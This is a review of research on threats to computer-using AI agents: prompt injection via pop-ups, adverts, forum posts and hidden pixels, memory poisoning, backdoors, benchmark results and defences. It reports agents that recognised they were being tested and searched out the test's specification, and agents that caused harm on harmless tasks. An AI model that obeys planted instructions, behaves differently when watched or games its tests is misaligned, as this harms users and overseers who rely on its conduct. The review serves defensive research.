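# "JARVIS or Ultron?": a survey of safety and security threats to computer-using agents

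## The survey: how it was made and how it classifies threats

A computer-using agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that operates a computer through its screen. It reads the screen, chooses a next step, and then clicks, types, scrolls or calls another program. People use these agents to order products, make reservations and fill in forms. Because the agent works inside real accounts and files, an error or an attack can result in a payment or a deleted document, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these dangers. It sorts the threats into sixteen kinds, classifies the proposed defences, and collects the benchmarks researchers use to test agents.

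The survey has nine authors, three of whom contributed equally: Ada Chen of Carnegie Mellon University, and Yongjiang Wu and Junyuan Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The other six work at universities in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The group posted a first version in May 2025 and published an enlarged one in July 2026 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading language technology conference. The title refers to two AI characters from Marvel. The authors explain in a footnote that JARVIS is a safe assistant and Ultron a system that turns adversarial, and that computer-using agents could turn out like either.

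### What the agent does, and why it can obey a stranger

Chen and colleagues' definition of computer-using agents covers four families that other researchers often treat separately: agents for desktop operating systems, agents for graphical interfaces in general, web agents, and agents that control devices such as phones. They divide each agent into three parts: perception, which takes in the screen; the brain, which decides what to do; and action, which carries out the decision.

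Suppose a user asks an agent to use a health app to find out what patients think of a doctor. The perception component takes a screenshot or reads the page's underlying code to get the search box, buttons and text. The brain, which is the language model together with its memory and planning, uses this and the request to choose a step, such as opening the doctor's profile. The action component turns that step into a click. The screen changes, and the cycle repeats until the agent has read the reviews and can summarise them.

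*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, by Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes the same cycle with one more step. Before the model reasons about a screenshot, the agent merges it with the user's instructions, its memory and the history of the task. The model works from this merged material, called its context.

Now suppose an attacker posted one of the reviews and included an instruction to book an appointment. A person would see at once that a stranger wrote it. But the agent's context contains both the user's request and the attacker's instruction, and nothing marks which one has authority, so the agent may book the appointment. The survey's first version uses this example, which comes from work by Zhan and colleagues in 2024.

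Jones and colleagues attribute the problem to missing records of where text came from. Agents treat text on a page as plausible guidance, especially where guidance normally appears, such as in tooltips and comment threads. Filtering a page's code offers little protection, because an agent that reads screenshots can pick up instructions from the rendered page. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains the same weakness by how agents rank sources of instructions. The developer should rank first, followed by the business running the agent, the user, and finally anything the agent merely encounters. Most agents give that last source a high degree of trust. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every attack on agents' tool use in the reviewed papers to it.

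Forms, error messages and installation pages contain many legitimate instructions that an agent needs to do its work, so having it ignore all on-screen instructions would not work as a defense.

Researchers call planting such malicious instructions prompt injection and distinguish two kinds. In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's own input to the agent, such as a destructive order added to a harmless request to open a calendar. In indirect prompt injection, they are in content the agent encounters while working, such as a web page, a file or a notification. The false review is an example of the indirect kind, which some authors also call environmental injection. Indirect injection requires much less of the attacker, who doesn't need access to the user's conversation and only has to write somewhere the agent will later read.

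### How the authors chose their papers

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar and OpenReview by keyword for papers from 2022 onward. They read each paper for relevance and dropped duplicates and papers that were not directly about threats to computer-using agents or defences against those threats. They kept 64 of the 623 papers they found for the first version of the survey, and 124 of more than 700 for the latest.

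The number of papers kept nearly doubled, while the pool they came from grew much less. Perhaps a large share of the newer papers were relevant, or perhaps the second screening admitted work that the first had left out. The survey describes its method too briefly to rule out either explanation. It also gives no list of keywords and no count of the papers removed for each reason, so another team could not repeat the search exactly. Chu, by contrast, publishes the search terms and a count at every stage, from 1,634 records down to 116 papers, but no second reader checked Chu's coding of those papers.

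### The sixteen threats

The survey's main division is between eight intrinsic threats, which come from the agent's own limits and need no attacker, and eight extrinsic threats, which an outside attacker or a malicious user starts. The authors also record each threat's source (the environment, the prompt, the model or the user), the part of the agent it affects, and the circumstances in which it arises.

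| Class | Threat | What happens | Part affected, going by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Interface misreading | The agent misjudges what a button, form or icon is for | Perception |
| Intrinsic | Scheduling errors | The agent takes steps in the wrong order or at the wrong time | Brain |
| Intrinsic | Misalignment | The agent's reasoning departs from the user's intent or the situation | Brain |
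| Intrinsic | Hallucination | The agent produces facts or actions with no basis in the task or on the screen | Brain |
| Intrinsic | Excessive context length | Page code and task history approach or exceed the model's input limit | Brain |
| Intrinsic | Social and cultural concerns | The agent fails to recognise or respect social norms | Brain |
| Intrinsic | Response latency | Too much time passes between the user's input and the agent's action | Brain, action |
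| Intrinsic | API call errors | The agent supplies wrong details when it calls another program | Action |
| Extrinsic | Adversarial attack | An attacker alters images, text or interface elements so that the agent misreads them | Perception |
| Extrinsic | Prompt injection | An attacker places instructions in the user's input or in content the agent meets | Perception, brain |
| Extrinsic | Jailbreak | Rephrased or added instructions get past the agent's safety rules | Brain, action |
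| Extrinsic | Memory attack | An attacker extracts or falsifies what the agent has stored | Brain, action |
| Extrinsic | Backdoor | A hidden trigger sets off behaviour that an attacker planted earlier | Brain, action |
| Extrinsic | Reasoning gap | Conflicting signals, such as an image and a text that disagree, cause a wrong inference | Brain |
| Extrinsic | System sabotage | An attacker gets the agent to damage files or processes on its host computer | Action |
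| Extrinsic | Web hacking | A user directs the agent to find and exploit flaws in websites | Action |

Most of the intrinsic threats are familiar failings of language models and interface software that become safety problems because the agent acts on them. For example, screenshots lose detail when software shrinks or compresses them, and the agent then clicks the wrong element. A mistake in a call that retrieves a screen's layout can expose private content that happens to be open.

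Memory attacks exploit the records that an agent keeps from one task to the next. In memory extraction, the attacker words a request to fit the agent's normal routine and receives other people's past queries in the answer. In memory injection, the attacker leaves a false record for the agent to retrieve later. The survey describes an injection attack called MINJA, which Dong and colleagues (2025) carried out using only ordinary queries. They led an agent to record that one patient's data was stored under another patient's name, so that a later user asking about the first patient would get reasoning based on the second. Chu reports that MINJA planted its records successfully 98.2% of the time. Such attacks are hard to notice because planting a record looks like a normal write to memory and the harm begins with a normal read, possibly weeks later.

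An attacker plants a backdoor even earlier, by tampering with the data used to train or fine-tune the model. The agent then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The trigger can be a phrase, an element in a page's code, or a small mark on the screen that the model has learned to associate with a certain click. Some attackers split the malicious behaviour into several pieces with separate triggers, which makes each piece harder for an inspector to recognise. An audit of the agent's memory would not find the backdoor, because it is stored in the model's weights.

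The survey covers indirect prompt injection at greatest length and divides it into five forms. The simplest is planted content, where the attacker writes instructions into a web page, a document or its metadata, or a comment on a site that the agent will visit. In the second form, the attacker adds deceptive interface elements. AdInject, a 2025 attack by Wang and colleagues, uses ordinary internet ad delivery to show a web agent a misleading advert, and other researchers have used desktop notifications. The third form uses hidden channels that a human user would hardly notice. One is the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers provide for screen readers. Another is a pattern of slightly altered pixels in the agent's screenshot.

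An attacker can also disguise the injection as part of the task. The malicious text may read like helpful advice for the user's current goal, or appear in fine print such as terms of service, which agents tend to process as uncritically as everything else. In a variant, a harmless request comes before the harmful one, and the agent continues without reconsidering its earlier reasoning. The last form is automated refinement, in which software tries many versions of an injection on an agent and builds new ones from those that succeed. The five forms overlap because automated refinement could produce injections of any of the other four.

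The first version's classification had only fifteen threats because it did not yet treat memory attacks as a separate class. The latest version also counts the environment, alongside the prompt, as a primary source of prompt injection. The second change matters because a computer-using agent spends most of its time reading material that other people wrote. Treating the prompt as the main source of injection suits a chatbot, which receives little except what its user types.

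### Do the classes hold?

A classification of threats should group similar attacks, partly so that someone building an agent can look up the right defences. Chen and colleagues do not always do this. They classify deceptive pop-ups, which Zhang, Yu and Yang tested in 2024, as adversarial attacks, but they classify the deceptive adverts of AdInject as prompt injection. In both cases an attacker puts an extra element on the screen and the agent clicks it. A pop-up containing text that tells the agent where to click fits both definitions, since it distorts what the agent perceives, as an adversarial attack does, and gives it instructions, as an injection does. Chen and colleagues also match each defence to particular threats. They list limits on the agent's environment as a defence against prompt injection but not against adversarial attacks, so a designer who looked up pop-ups would miss that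 defence.

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic threats is also less firm than the table implies. The survey cites a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues under both misalignment and adversarial attacks. The study found that irrelevant content on a screen can distract an agent even when nobody means any harm. Both citations are reasonable, because the weakness is the same whether the content got there by accident or by design. The classes differ in whether somebody intended harm, which the agent cannot observe. For a related reason, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) avoids sorting threats into exclusive "internal" and "external" classes. One attack can enter from outside, corrupt the agent's reasoning, settle in its memory and only later cause an unauthorised action.

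System sabotage and web hacking raise another difficulty because they name outcomes, while the other extrinsic threats mostly name methods. An attacker could cause sabotage through a jailbreak, an injection or a backdoor. The survey's example of sabotage is a request for a program that overwhelms the operating system. The request is disguised as a stress test, so it would serve equally well as an example of a jailbreak. In web hacking, a malicious user uses the agent to attack somebody else's website, so the agent is not the victim.

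Baek and colleagues avoid the mixture by giving each threat four sets of labels: the part of the system affected, the boundary across which the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tried it. Under this scheme, a deceptive pop-up and a deceptive advert would receive nearly the same labels, and sabotage would appear as a consequence. The last set is also useful because it separates threats that researchers have demonstrated from those they have only described. However, the labels do not record the order of events, so they cannot show how one compromise led to the next.

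Jones and colleagues get a similar benefit more simply, by allowing an attack to belong to several classes. They sort risks into seven classes, largely by which boundary in the system fails, and they drew these classes from attacks on working products, chiefly OpenAI's agent Operator. In one attack, they laid a harmless-looking button over a hidden payment form, which they put in four classes: interface deception, bypassing human approval, indirect prompt injection, and confusion between the agent's identity and the user's. Their list is mixed too, since one class, running an attacker's code, is plainly an outcome, but allowing several classes per attack does less damage than forcing a choice of one.

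There is good reason to include response latency in the table, even though it seems less serious than a backdoor, because it helps make some attacks possible. In one attack that "JARVIS or Ultron?" describes elsewhere, a notification appears milliseconds before the agent's intended click and receives the click instead. This works only because time passes between the agent's last look at the screen and its action, which security engineers call a gap between time of check and time of use. The survey's two lists cannot show this connection between latency and attacks.

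*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team in Beijing, builds its framework around connections of this sort. It crosses almost the same three parts (perception, decision and execution) with four stages in an agent's life (creation, deployment, operation and maintenance). Each problem is assigned to the earliest stage at which someone introduced it or could have limited it. For instance, the decision to keep a persistent memory belongs to deployment, while misuse of that memory during a task belongs to operation. A failure that a user sees on the screen may therefore trace back to permissions that someone set too broadly months before. The paper presents the framework as an aid to analysis and does not claim that real incidents fit neatly into its cells.

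Memory attacks and backdoors also differ in timing, but the survey again blurs the boundary. Chen and colleagues define a backdoor as something inserted during training or fine-tuning. But their examples include an attack that places the trigger and the malicious content in documents the agent retrieves while running, without changing the model. That is closer to poisoned memory, and cleaning the training data would not remove it. Chu would separate the two by asking which of seven layers of the system holds the payload and how much time passes before it does harm: within a single call to the model, within one session, across sessions, or with no limit set by sessions. Chu argues that a defence confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from how Chu defines the layers, so it is better read as advice on where to put controls than as a finding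 about agents.

Chen and colleagues have a reason to accept some untidiness. Web agents, phone agents and desktop agents have been studied in separate literatures, and the authors wanted one scheme to cover all three, with threats, defences and benchmarks under the same headings. In an appendix, they compare their work with nine other surveys on six points, including a focus on safety, coverage of every platform, and a mapping from threats to defences. They credit their own survey with all six points and no other survey with more than three. They chose the points to bring out what is distinctive about their survey, so the score does not show that their classification is better.

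The argument for breadth is still sound. A false notification works much the same on a phone as on a laptop, so someone who builds one kind of agent can learn from attacks on the other. The broader surveys by Chu and by Baek and colleagues cover agents that may never look at a screen, and they have no class for an agent that simply misreads a button. Jones and colleagues focus on computer-using agents, but they start from a hostile attacker and so say little about ordinary malfunction. The sixteen threats in "JARVIS or Ultron?" work well as a checklist, but they are less reliable for counting attacks or assigning each attack to a single class.

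They also do not show which dangers are the most serious. Chen and colleagues state as a limitation that they did not measure the relative effectiveness of the threats or the defences.

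## Controlled experiments: what agents do in test environments

Researchers measure these dangers by attacking agents in test environments, where no real user can get hurt. They copy a website or set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. They give the agent a harmless task, such as commenting on a post, and plant an attack where the agent will come across it. The agent works until it finishes, gives up or reaches a step limit. A judge then decides whether the attack worked.

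The judge of a test run can be a rule, a language model or a person. A rule checks the state of the environment after the run, for example whether a file is gone. It is consistent, but it misses agents that tried to obey the attacker and failed. A language model can detect such attempts by reading the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, although Chen and colleagues note that its verdicts can be inconsistent. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *RedTeamCUA* that the attack may also mislead the judging model, because the record contains the planted instruction. People are the best judges of ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have their own biases. Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Harm*, compared an automated judge with human annotators and got scores of 0.76 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare agents whose results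 differ widely, but not agents with similar results.

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. Some add an attempt rate, the share of attack tasks in which the agent starts to follow the attacker, whether or not it finishes.

### The pop-up study of 2024

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now long out of date, but many later researchers built on the experiment or argued with it. The agents attempted 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that runs ordinary applications in a virtual machine, and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses copies of websites. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also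 received the accessibility tree and numbered tags for the elements on the screen.

The researchers drew a pop-up on the screen whenever there was enough free space. The pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at a certain position, and a fake "OK" button. For agents that read the accessibility tree, the researchers repeated the message there in a text description.

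On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared, with rates of about 93% on the desktop tasks and 73% on the web tasks. Average task success fell from about 35% to 18.5%, a relative drop of 47%. Success fell most on the desktop tasks, and no agent completed more than 10% of them under attack. Many of the web tasks needed five steps or fewer, but the desktop tasks needed more, so agents that kept clicking pop-ups reached the 15-step limit.

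The researchers discarded each click and opened no malicious page, so the drop in task success reflects wasted steps. The experiment did not test what a fake download or sign-in page would have done next.

The 86% is also a share of steps, not tasks, and the difference matters most when the rate is low. In one test, an agent given a defensive prompt clicked a reworded pop-up in only 10.4% of steps, but at least once in 44% of tasks. The per-task figure is more important if one click can install malware.

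In the main test, the attacker knew what the user had asked for. When the researchers replaced this knowledge with a guess based on the screen's contents, the rate for GPT-4o on the web tasks fell from 62% to 8%. With a fake virus warning, it was 1%, but on the desktop tasks a screenshot-only agent running GPT-4 Turbo clicked the warning in 90% of steps. Blank pop-ups attracted almost no clicks from either model, so the clicks depended on the text.

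*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) objects that studies of this kind give the attacker too much power. Someone who posts on an ordinary website cannot draw pop-ups over it. Zhang, Yu and Yang had named other routes, including paid advertising and malicious scripts injected into a vulnerable site. The advertising route seems plausible, since AdInject relied on it. The assumption that the attacker knows the user's request is harder to defend.

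The simple defences did little. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. Also telling it to ignore on-screen instructions to click reduced the rate by about a quarter on average, but hardly at all on the web tasks. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement still left rates above 55%. In some cases the agent's written reasoning was correct and named the right field to click, but the agent clicked the pop-up instead, so a judge that read only the reasoning would have missed the attack.

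Later models have not uniformly done better. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) included 50 tasks with pop-ups or adverts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the risky action in 84% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65% and GPT-4.1 in 14%. A language model judged that GPT-4.1 had intended the action in 96% of cases, so its low completion rate may reflect failed attempts more than caution. The researchers favoured tasks that often triggered the risk, which raises all these rates.

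*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) removes two weaknesses of the original test. Its pop-ups imitated routine notices, such as an expired session, and used the same text whatever the user had asked for. An attack succeeded only if the agent went beyond clicking and typed something into a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a file. Without any defence, this happened in 92% of runs for an agent that saw only screenshots and 89% for one that also received a list of the page's elements. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

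Frontier models did better in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026), which hides persuasive instructions in parts of a web page. Attacks redirected six models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These tests differ too much in their attacks and scoring to show a trend, and none covers the leading models of late 2026.

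### Starting an attack and finishing it

In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues gave the attacker only the powers of an ordinary user. The attacker could write an issue on a copy of GitLab, a code-sharing site, or a post on a copy of Reddit. They wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on an account, and combined each with two harmless user tasks and two ways of planting the attacker's text, which gave 84 cases. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had been diverted from its task, and a rule to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

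Agents began following the attacker far more often than they finished the attacker's task. OpenAI's o1 began in 86% of cases and finished in 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began in 54% and finished in 4%, and GPT-4o, working from a text version of the page, began in 32% and finished in 1%. The researchers reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it often took a first step for the attacker, then got lost and clicked on things that served neither the attacker's goal nor the user's. They called this "security through incompetence". This protection is weak because it disappears as agents improve.

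WASP has other limitations too. In one of its user tasks, the agent posts a fixed comment on an issue, which it can do without reading the description that contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) therefore replaces it with a task in which the right comment depends on the description. *ceLLMate* (2025) also criticizes WASP's attacks for being fixed and no longer challenging newer models much. Because of these problems, a low WASP score today is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

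Liao and colleagues designed RedTeamCUA to separate an agent's willingness to follow malicious instructions from its skill, and to test attacks that start on the web and target the operating system. The agents work in a virtual machine connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. For example, a user might ask for help installing some software, and a forum comment about that software might contain an instruction to delete a system file. The benchmark's 864 cases combine 9 user goals, 24 attacker goals and 4 variations in wording. In the main test, the agent starts on the page that contains the attack, so it encounters the attack even if it navigates poorly. An attack counts as successful if it works in at least one of three runs.

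GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 66% and an attempt rate of 92%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rates of 43% and 64%. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rates, 8% and 14%, but this assumes that a person steps in whenever Operator shows a warning or asks for approval during the attack. With a user who approves everything, the attack success rate rose to 31%.

The gap between attempts and successes is clearest for file theft. Agents tried to send stolen files out through the forum or the file-sharing site in 8% to 88% of cases, but none succeeded.

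The researchers then picked 50 cases with especially high success rates and made agents start from the beginning and find the page themselves. They later added newer Claude models and sorted the outcomes by hand.

| Agent (computer-use version) | Attack succeeded | Agent never reached the attack | Agent detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 11 | 0 |
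| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

As the models became better at navigating, attacks succeeded more often, up to 83% of the time for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did everything the attacker wanted in only half the cases, and in the other half it recognised the attack and kept to the user's task. Unlike earlier models, it never got lost or failed partway, so attacks failed only when it recognised them. These percentages overstate the general risk because the cases were selected for being dangerous.

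*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks that reach the user's own files. Its 306 cases use copies of five services, including Amazon and an email client, and place the malicious instructions in visible pop-ups, emails and chat messages. Three language models voted on whether the agent had attempted the attack and whether it had completed it. On some services, attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents with full computer access and up to 100% of the time against browser-only agents. Whether the agent met the attack early or late in its task made little difference. Agents were more likely to adopt the malicious task when it resembled what the user had asked for.

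An attack can work without readable text. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of an image so that an agent that captures it in a screenshot takes actions chosen by the attacker. This is harder than fooling a model that receives the image directly, because an agent has other components between the image and the model that the attacker does not control. Attackers also usually need access to the model's internals, or to a similar model, to work out which pixels to change. Written injections need neither, so they are the more likely threat to a closed commercial agent.

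### Harm without an outside attacker

The eight intrinsic threats in the survey have received less testing, and the results depend heavily on how researchers build the test. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed models screens with irrelevant but innocent material, such as pop-up boxes, recommendations and chat messages. The models had to choose the next action, but nobody carried it out. Pop-up boxes covered the controls the agent needed, while chat messages drew it towards a wrong action. Prompting the models to reason in words first helped them interpret the screen but also made them more distractible. Better perception alone may not solve the problem, since an agent that reads more of the screen also takes in more distractions.

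OS-Harm has 150 tasks in a virtual machine, divided among deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and model misbehavior. In the model misbehavior tasks, the user's instruction is harmless and there is no attacker, but the agent may still do damage. Kuntz and colleagues tested models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them complied with many requests for deliberate misuse, but they only "occasionally" performed unsafe actions on their own.

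*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports much worse results than OS-Harm. It introduces OS-Blind, a set of 300 tasks with harmless instructions. Most agents caused harm more than 90% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73% of tasks. The two benchmarks' results probably differ because OS-Blind places its harmless instructions in harmful environments. Neither figure estimates how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

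*SEAM* (2026) tests everyday hazards that an agent can recognize only by combining two harmless facts from different screens, such as an allergy on one and an ingredient on another.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied harm that builds up from steps that each look legitimate. In a typical case, the agent is told to fix broken software and fill in missing content, but only harmful content makes the software work. The benchmark has 2,653 cases, with outcomes such as data theft and destroyed files. The agents work mainly through files and typed commands and hardly read a screen, so the benchmark tests computer use in a broad sense. A language model judged the complete record of each run.

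Attack success rates ranged from 20% to 83%, mostly with open models. The software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools and permissions, had a large effect. Attacks on Kimi-K2, for example, succeeded 71% of the time in an open-source framework called OpenClaw and 25% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The newer Kimi-K2.5 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 50% in OpenClaw and 78% in Claude Code, and GLM-4.6 also did worse in Claude Code. These results contradict Feng and colleagues' conclusion that OpenClaw is consistently the riskier of the two. The results support treating a safety score as specific to one combination of model and surrounding software. A low attack success rate is also ambiguous, because an agent too weak to repair the software in the test would look as safe as one that noticed the harm and refused.

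### What a score can hide

A plain task success rate has the opposite problem, because it counts a task as a success even when the agent reaches its goal in a dangerous way. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is a benchmark built around such unsafe shortcuts. A measure called completion under the policy excludes them by counting only tasks the agent completes without breaking any of the rules set for it. An agent that books the right flight but shares the user's passport number without permission gets no credit.

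Another measure, net resilient performance, combines usefulness and resistance to attack in one number. It is calculated as PNA × (1 − ASR), where PNA is the agent's task success rate without an attack and ASR is the attack success rate. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks and 40% of attacks against it succeed, it scores 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. If a second agent completes 50% of its tasks and 5% of attacks succeed, it scores 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. The scores are almost the same, but the first agent is eight times as likely to do what an attacker wants. Before an agent is given access to a bank account, it is therefore safer to check the two rates separately.

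Studies define attack success rate differently. Zhang, Yu and Yang counted clicks per step, Evtimov and colleagues checked the final state of a website, and Liao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three runs. Ranking their respective figures of 86%, 17% and 66% against each other would be a mistake.

The survey lists 29 benchmarks and groups them by setting: websites, phones, and a general group that includes tool use, mixed environments and broader awareness of risk. Several do not involve a screen. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two well-known tests of prompt injection, examine how a model calls other programs after reading malicious text. According to Yang and colleagues, AgentDojo runs its 629 cases in a code emulator, and InjecAgent presents its 1,054 cases as questions and answers. Evtimov and colleagues say that InjecAgent has no way to check whether the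 attacker's goal was achieved. Such tests need few resources and help show whether a model follows an attacker's instructions, but they cannot detect whether an agent misreads a button or clicks on a disguised one.

### From the test to the world

None of these experiments can measure how often attacks occur outside the test environment. Every case in WASP contains an attack, so its results describe what happens when an agent encounters one. The risk to a user also depends on how many of the pages, emails and files their agent reads are malicious.

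The experiments are also a poor guide to finished products. Researchers often connect a model to generic software of their own, without the filters, approval requests and blocked sites that a company may add. These safeguards can make a large difference. In RedTeamCUA, attacks on Operator succeeded 8% of the time if the user heeded its warnings and 31% if the user approved everything. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between.

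Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that researchers should report the worst results and the spread across repeated runs, because an agent that behaves safely in one run may not do so in the next. They also describe agents that worked out during a long web-search test that they were being tested, and then looked for the test's specification online. An agent that recognises a copied website as a test might behave more carefully there than on the real one.

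## Tests of defences: what has been shown to work

Chen and colleagues sort the proposed defences into fourteen classes and match each class to the threats it addresses. The table below keeps these matches but arranges the classes by where they act.

| Where it acts | Defence | Matched threats |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and input | Environmental constraints | Prompt injection |
| Environment and input | Input validation | Jailbreak |
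| Environment and input | Defensive prompting | Adversarial attack, prompt injection |
| Environment and input | Combined perception methods | Interface misreading, excessive context length |
| Model | Data sanitisation | Memory attack, backdoor |
| Model | Adversarial training | Adversarial attack |
| Model | Model inspection | Prompt injection, memory attack, backdoor |
| Model | Continuous learning | Prompt injection |
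| Model | Improved planning | Scheduling errors, response latency, API call errors, reasoning gap |
| Output | Output monitoring | Misalignment, hallucination, system sabotage, web hacking |
| Several agents | Cross-verification | Adversarial attack, jailbreak, backdoor |
| Several agents | Topology-guided defence | Prompt injection |
| People and rules | Transparency | Misalignment, hallucination |
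| People and rules | Regulatory compliance | Misalignment, hallucination, social and cultural concerns |

Environmental constraints limit what an agent can reach. For example, a developer can run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and watch for risky calls to other programs. Chen and colleagues warn that a confined agent may be less capable when real-world conditions change.

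In adversarial training, developers add manipulated inputs to the training data so that the model learns to resist them, but they have to anticipate the attacks.

Output monitoring checks an action after the agent chooses it and before it takes effect. One such system, VeriSafe Agent, translates the user's request into formal rules and blocks any on-screen operation that breaks them. The checking adds overhead.

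In cross-verification, a guard agent reviews another agent's output and blocks it if it looks harmful. This requires the agents to coordinate and makes responses slower. Transparency measures include audit logs, which record the agent's decisions so that a person can trace a mistake. Developers have to store these logs, protect any private information in them and decide how much detail users can follow.

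### Checking the matches

"JARVIS or Ultron?" lists five classes of defence against prompt injection, but only one each against reasoning gap attacks, system sabotage and web hacking. Six of the eight intrinsic threats also have only one.

The five classes of defence leave someone who runs a single agent with two main options against injection, environmental constraints and defensive prompting. Topology-guided defences monitor how several agents communicate and cut off those that behave suspiciously, so they do not help with a single agent. Chen and colleagues also discuss continuous learning mainly for groups of agents, and their only example of model inspection that bears on injection comes from the same study as the topology-guided defences. The pop-up study of 2024 found that defensive prompts had little effect.

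The survey's matches are also doubtful where it pairs a defence with only one threat. It matches environmental constraints, such as sandboxes, only to prompt injection, but a sandbox should also limit the damage from system sabotage, whatever led the agent to attempt it.

Three papers name prompt injection in their titles, but Chen and colleagues put them in classes of defence that the survey does not match to that threat. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for data that an agent retrieves, such as emails and transaction records. A second language model looks for instructions that do not belong in the data and copies them out. Software then deletes the matching text and passes the rest to the agent, which can continue with the user's task. Chen and colleagues describe PromptArmor as a filter for the user's own input and class it as input validation, which they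 match only to jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues designed it against injections, which they distinguish from jailbreaks.

The survey also classes *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) as input validation, although the system intervenes when the agent is about to call another program. It labels data by trustworthiness and privacy, works out which data influenced the planned call, and asks the user for approval only if the call could break the security rules. Tracking influence selectively is important because, if every label spread to everything the agent did afterwards, the user would face constant requests and might start approving them without reading them.

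The third paper, on cross-verification, is *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its system runs each prompt once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the content, while keeping the retrieved data. It flags tool calls that appear in both runs. If the agent makes the same call without the user's request, the data probably caused it, which suggests that someone planted an instruction there. The survey reverses this mechanism, saying that the system masks the injection and flags differences.

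At least one of the cited defences has nothing to do with computer use. *GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) helps robots pass through doorways and intersections without colliding. Chen and colleagues cite it under both environmental constraints and regulatory compliance because it keeps each robot within a safe region, but it provides no evidence that a similar boundary would protect a computer. They also list BrowserART under input validation, although it is a set of 100 harmful browser tasks for testing agents and does not protect them.

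### Results from text-based tests

PromptArmor, RTBAS and MELON all did well on the text-based benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024). With GPT-4.1 as both agent and filter, PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate from 54.5% to zero. It also raised the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 64% to 72%, because the agent could continue once the filter had removed the injection. With the older GPT-3.5 as the filter, 6.8% of attacks succeeded. Simpler defences did much worse in the same test. Marking retrieved text with delimiters left the rate at 51.5%, and repeating the user's request left it at 29.9%.

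MELON reduced the average attack success rate for GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.2%. The starting rate is lower than PromptArmor's partly because Zhu and colleagues averaged over four attack wordings, while Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of their four wordings worked. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and it reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 68%. Its nine false alarms all came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard these tasks as real security risks, but they are also the kind of task people want an assistant to do.

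RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and cost about 2% of task success under attack.

These results may not carry over to agents that work through a screen. MELON can detect that two calls would send an email to the same recipient, but two clicks at nearby coordinates could do different things. PromptArmor deletes a sentence from text, which is harder to do in a screenshot.

### A planner that never sees the screen

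A stricter approach keeps untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, for text-based agents in 2025. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted it for computer-using agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026).

The design uses separate models for planning and perception. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads the screen. The perception model reads the screen, but it can only answer questions written into the program, such as where the search box is. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fills in the answers without passing them to the planner.

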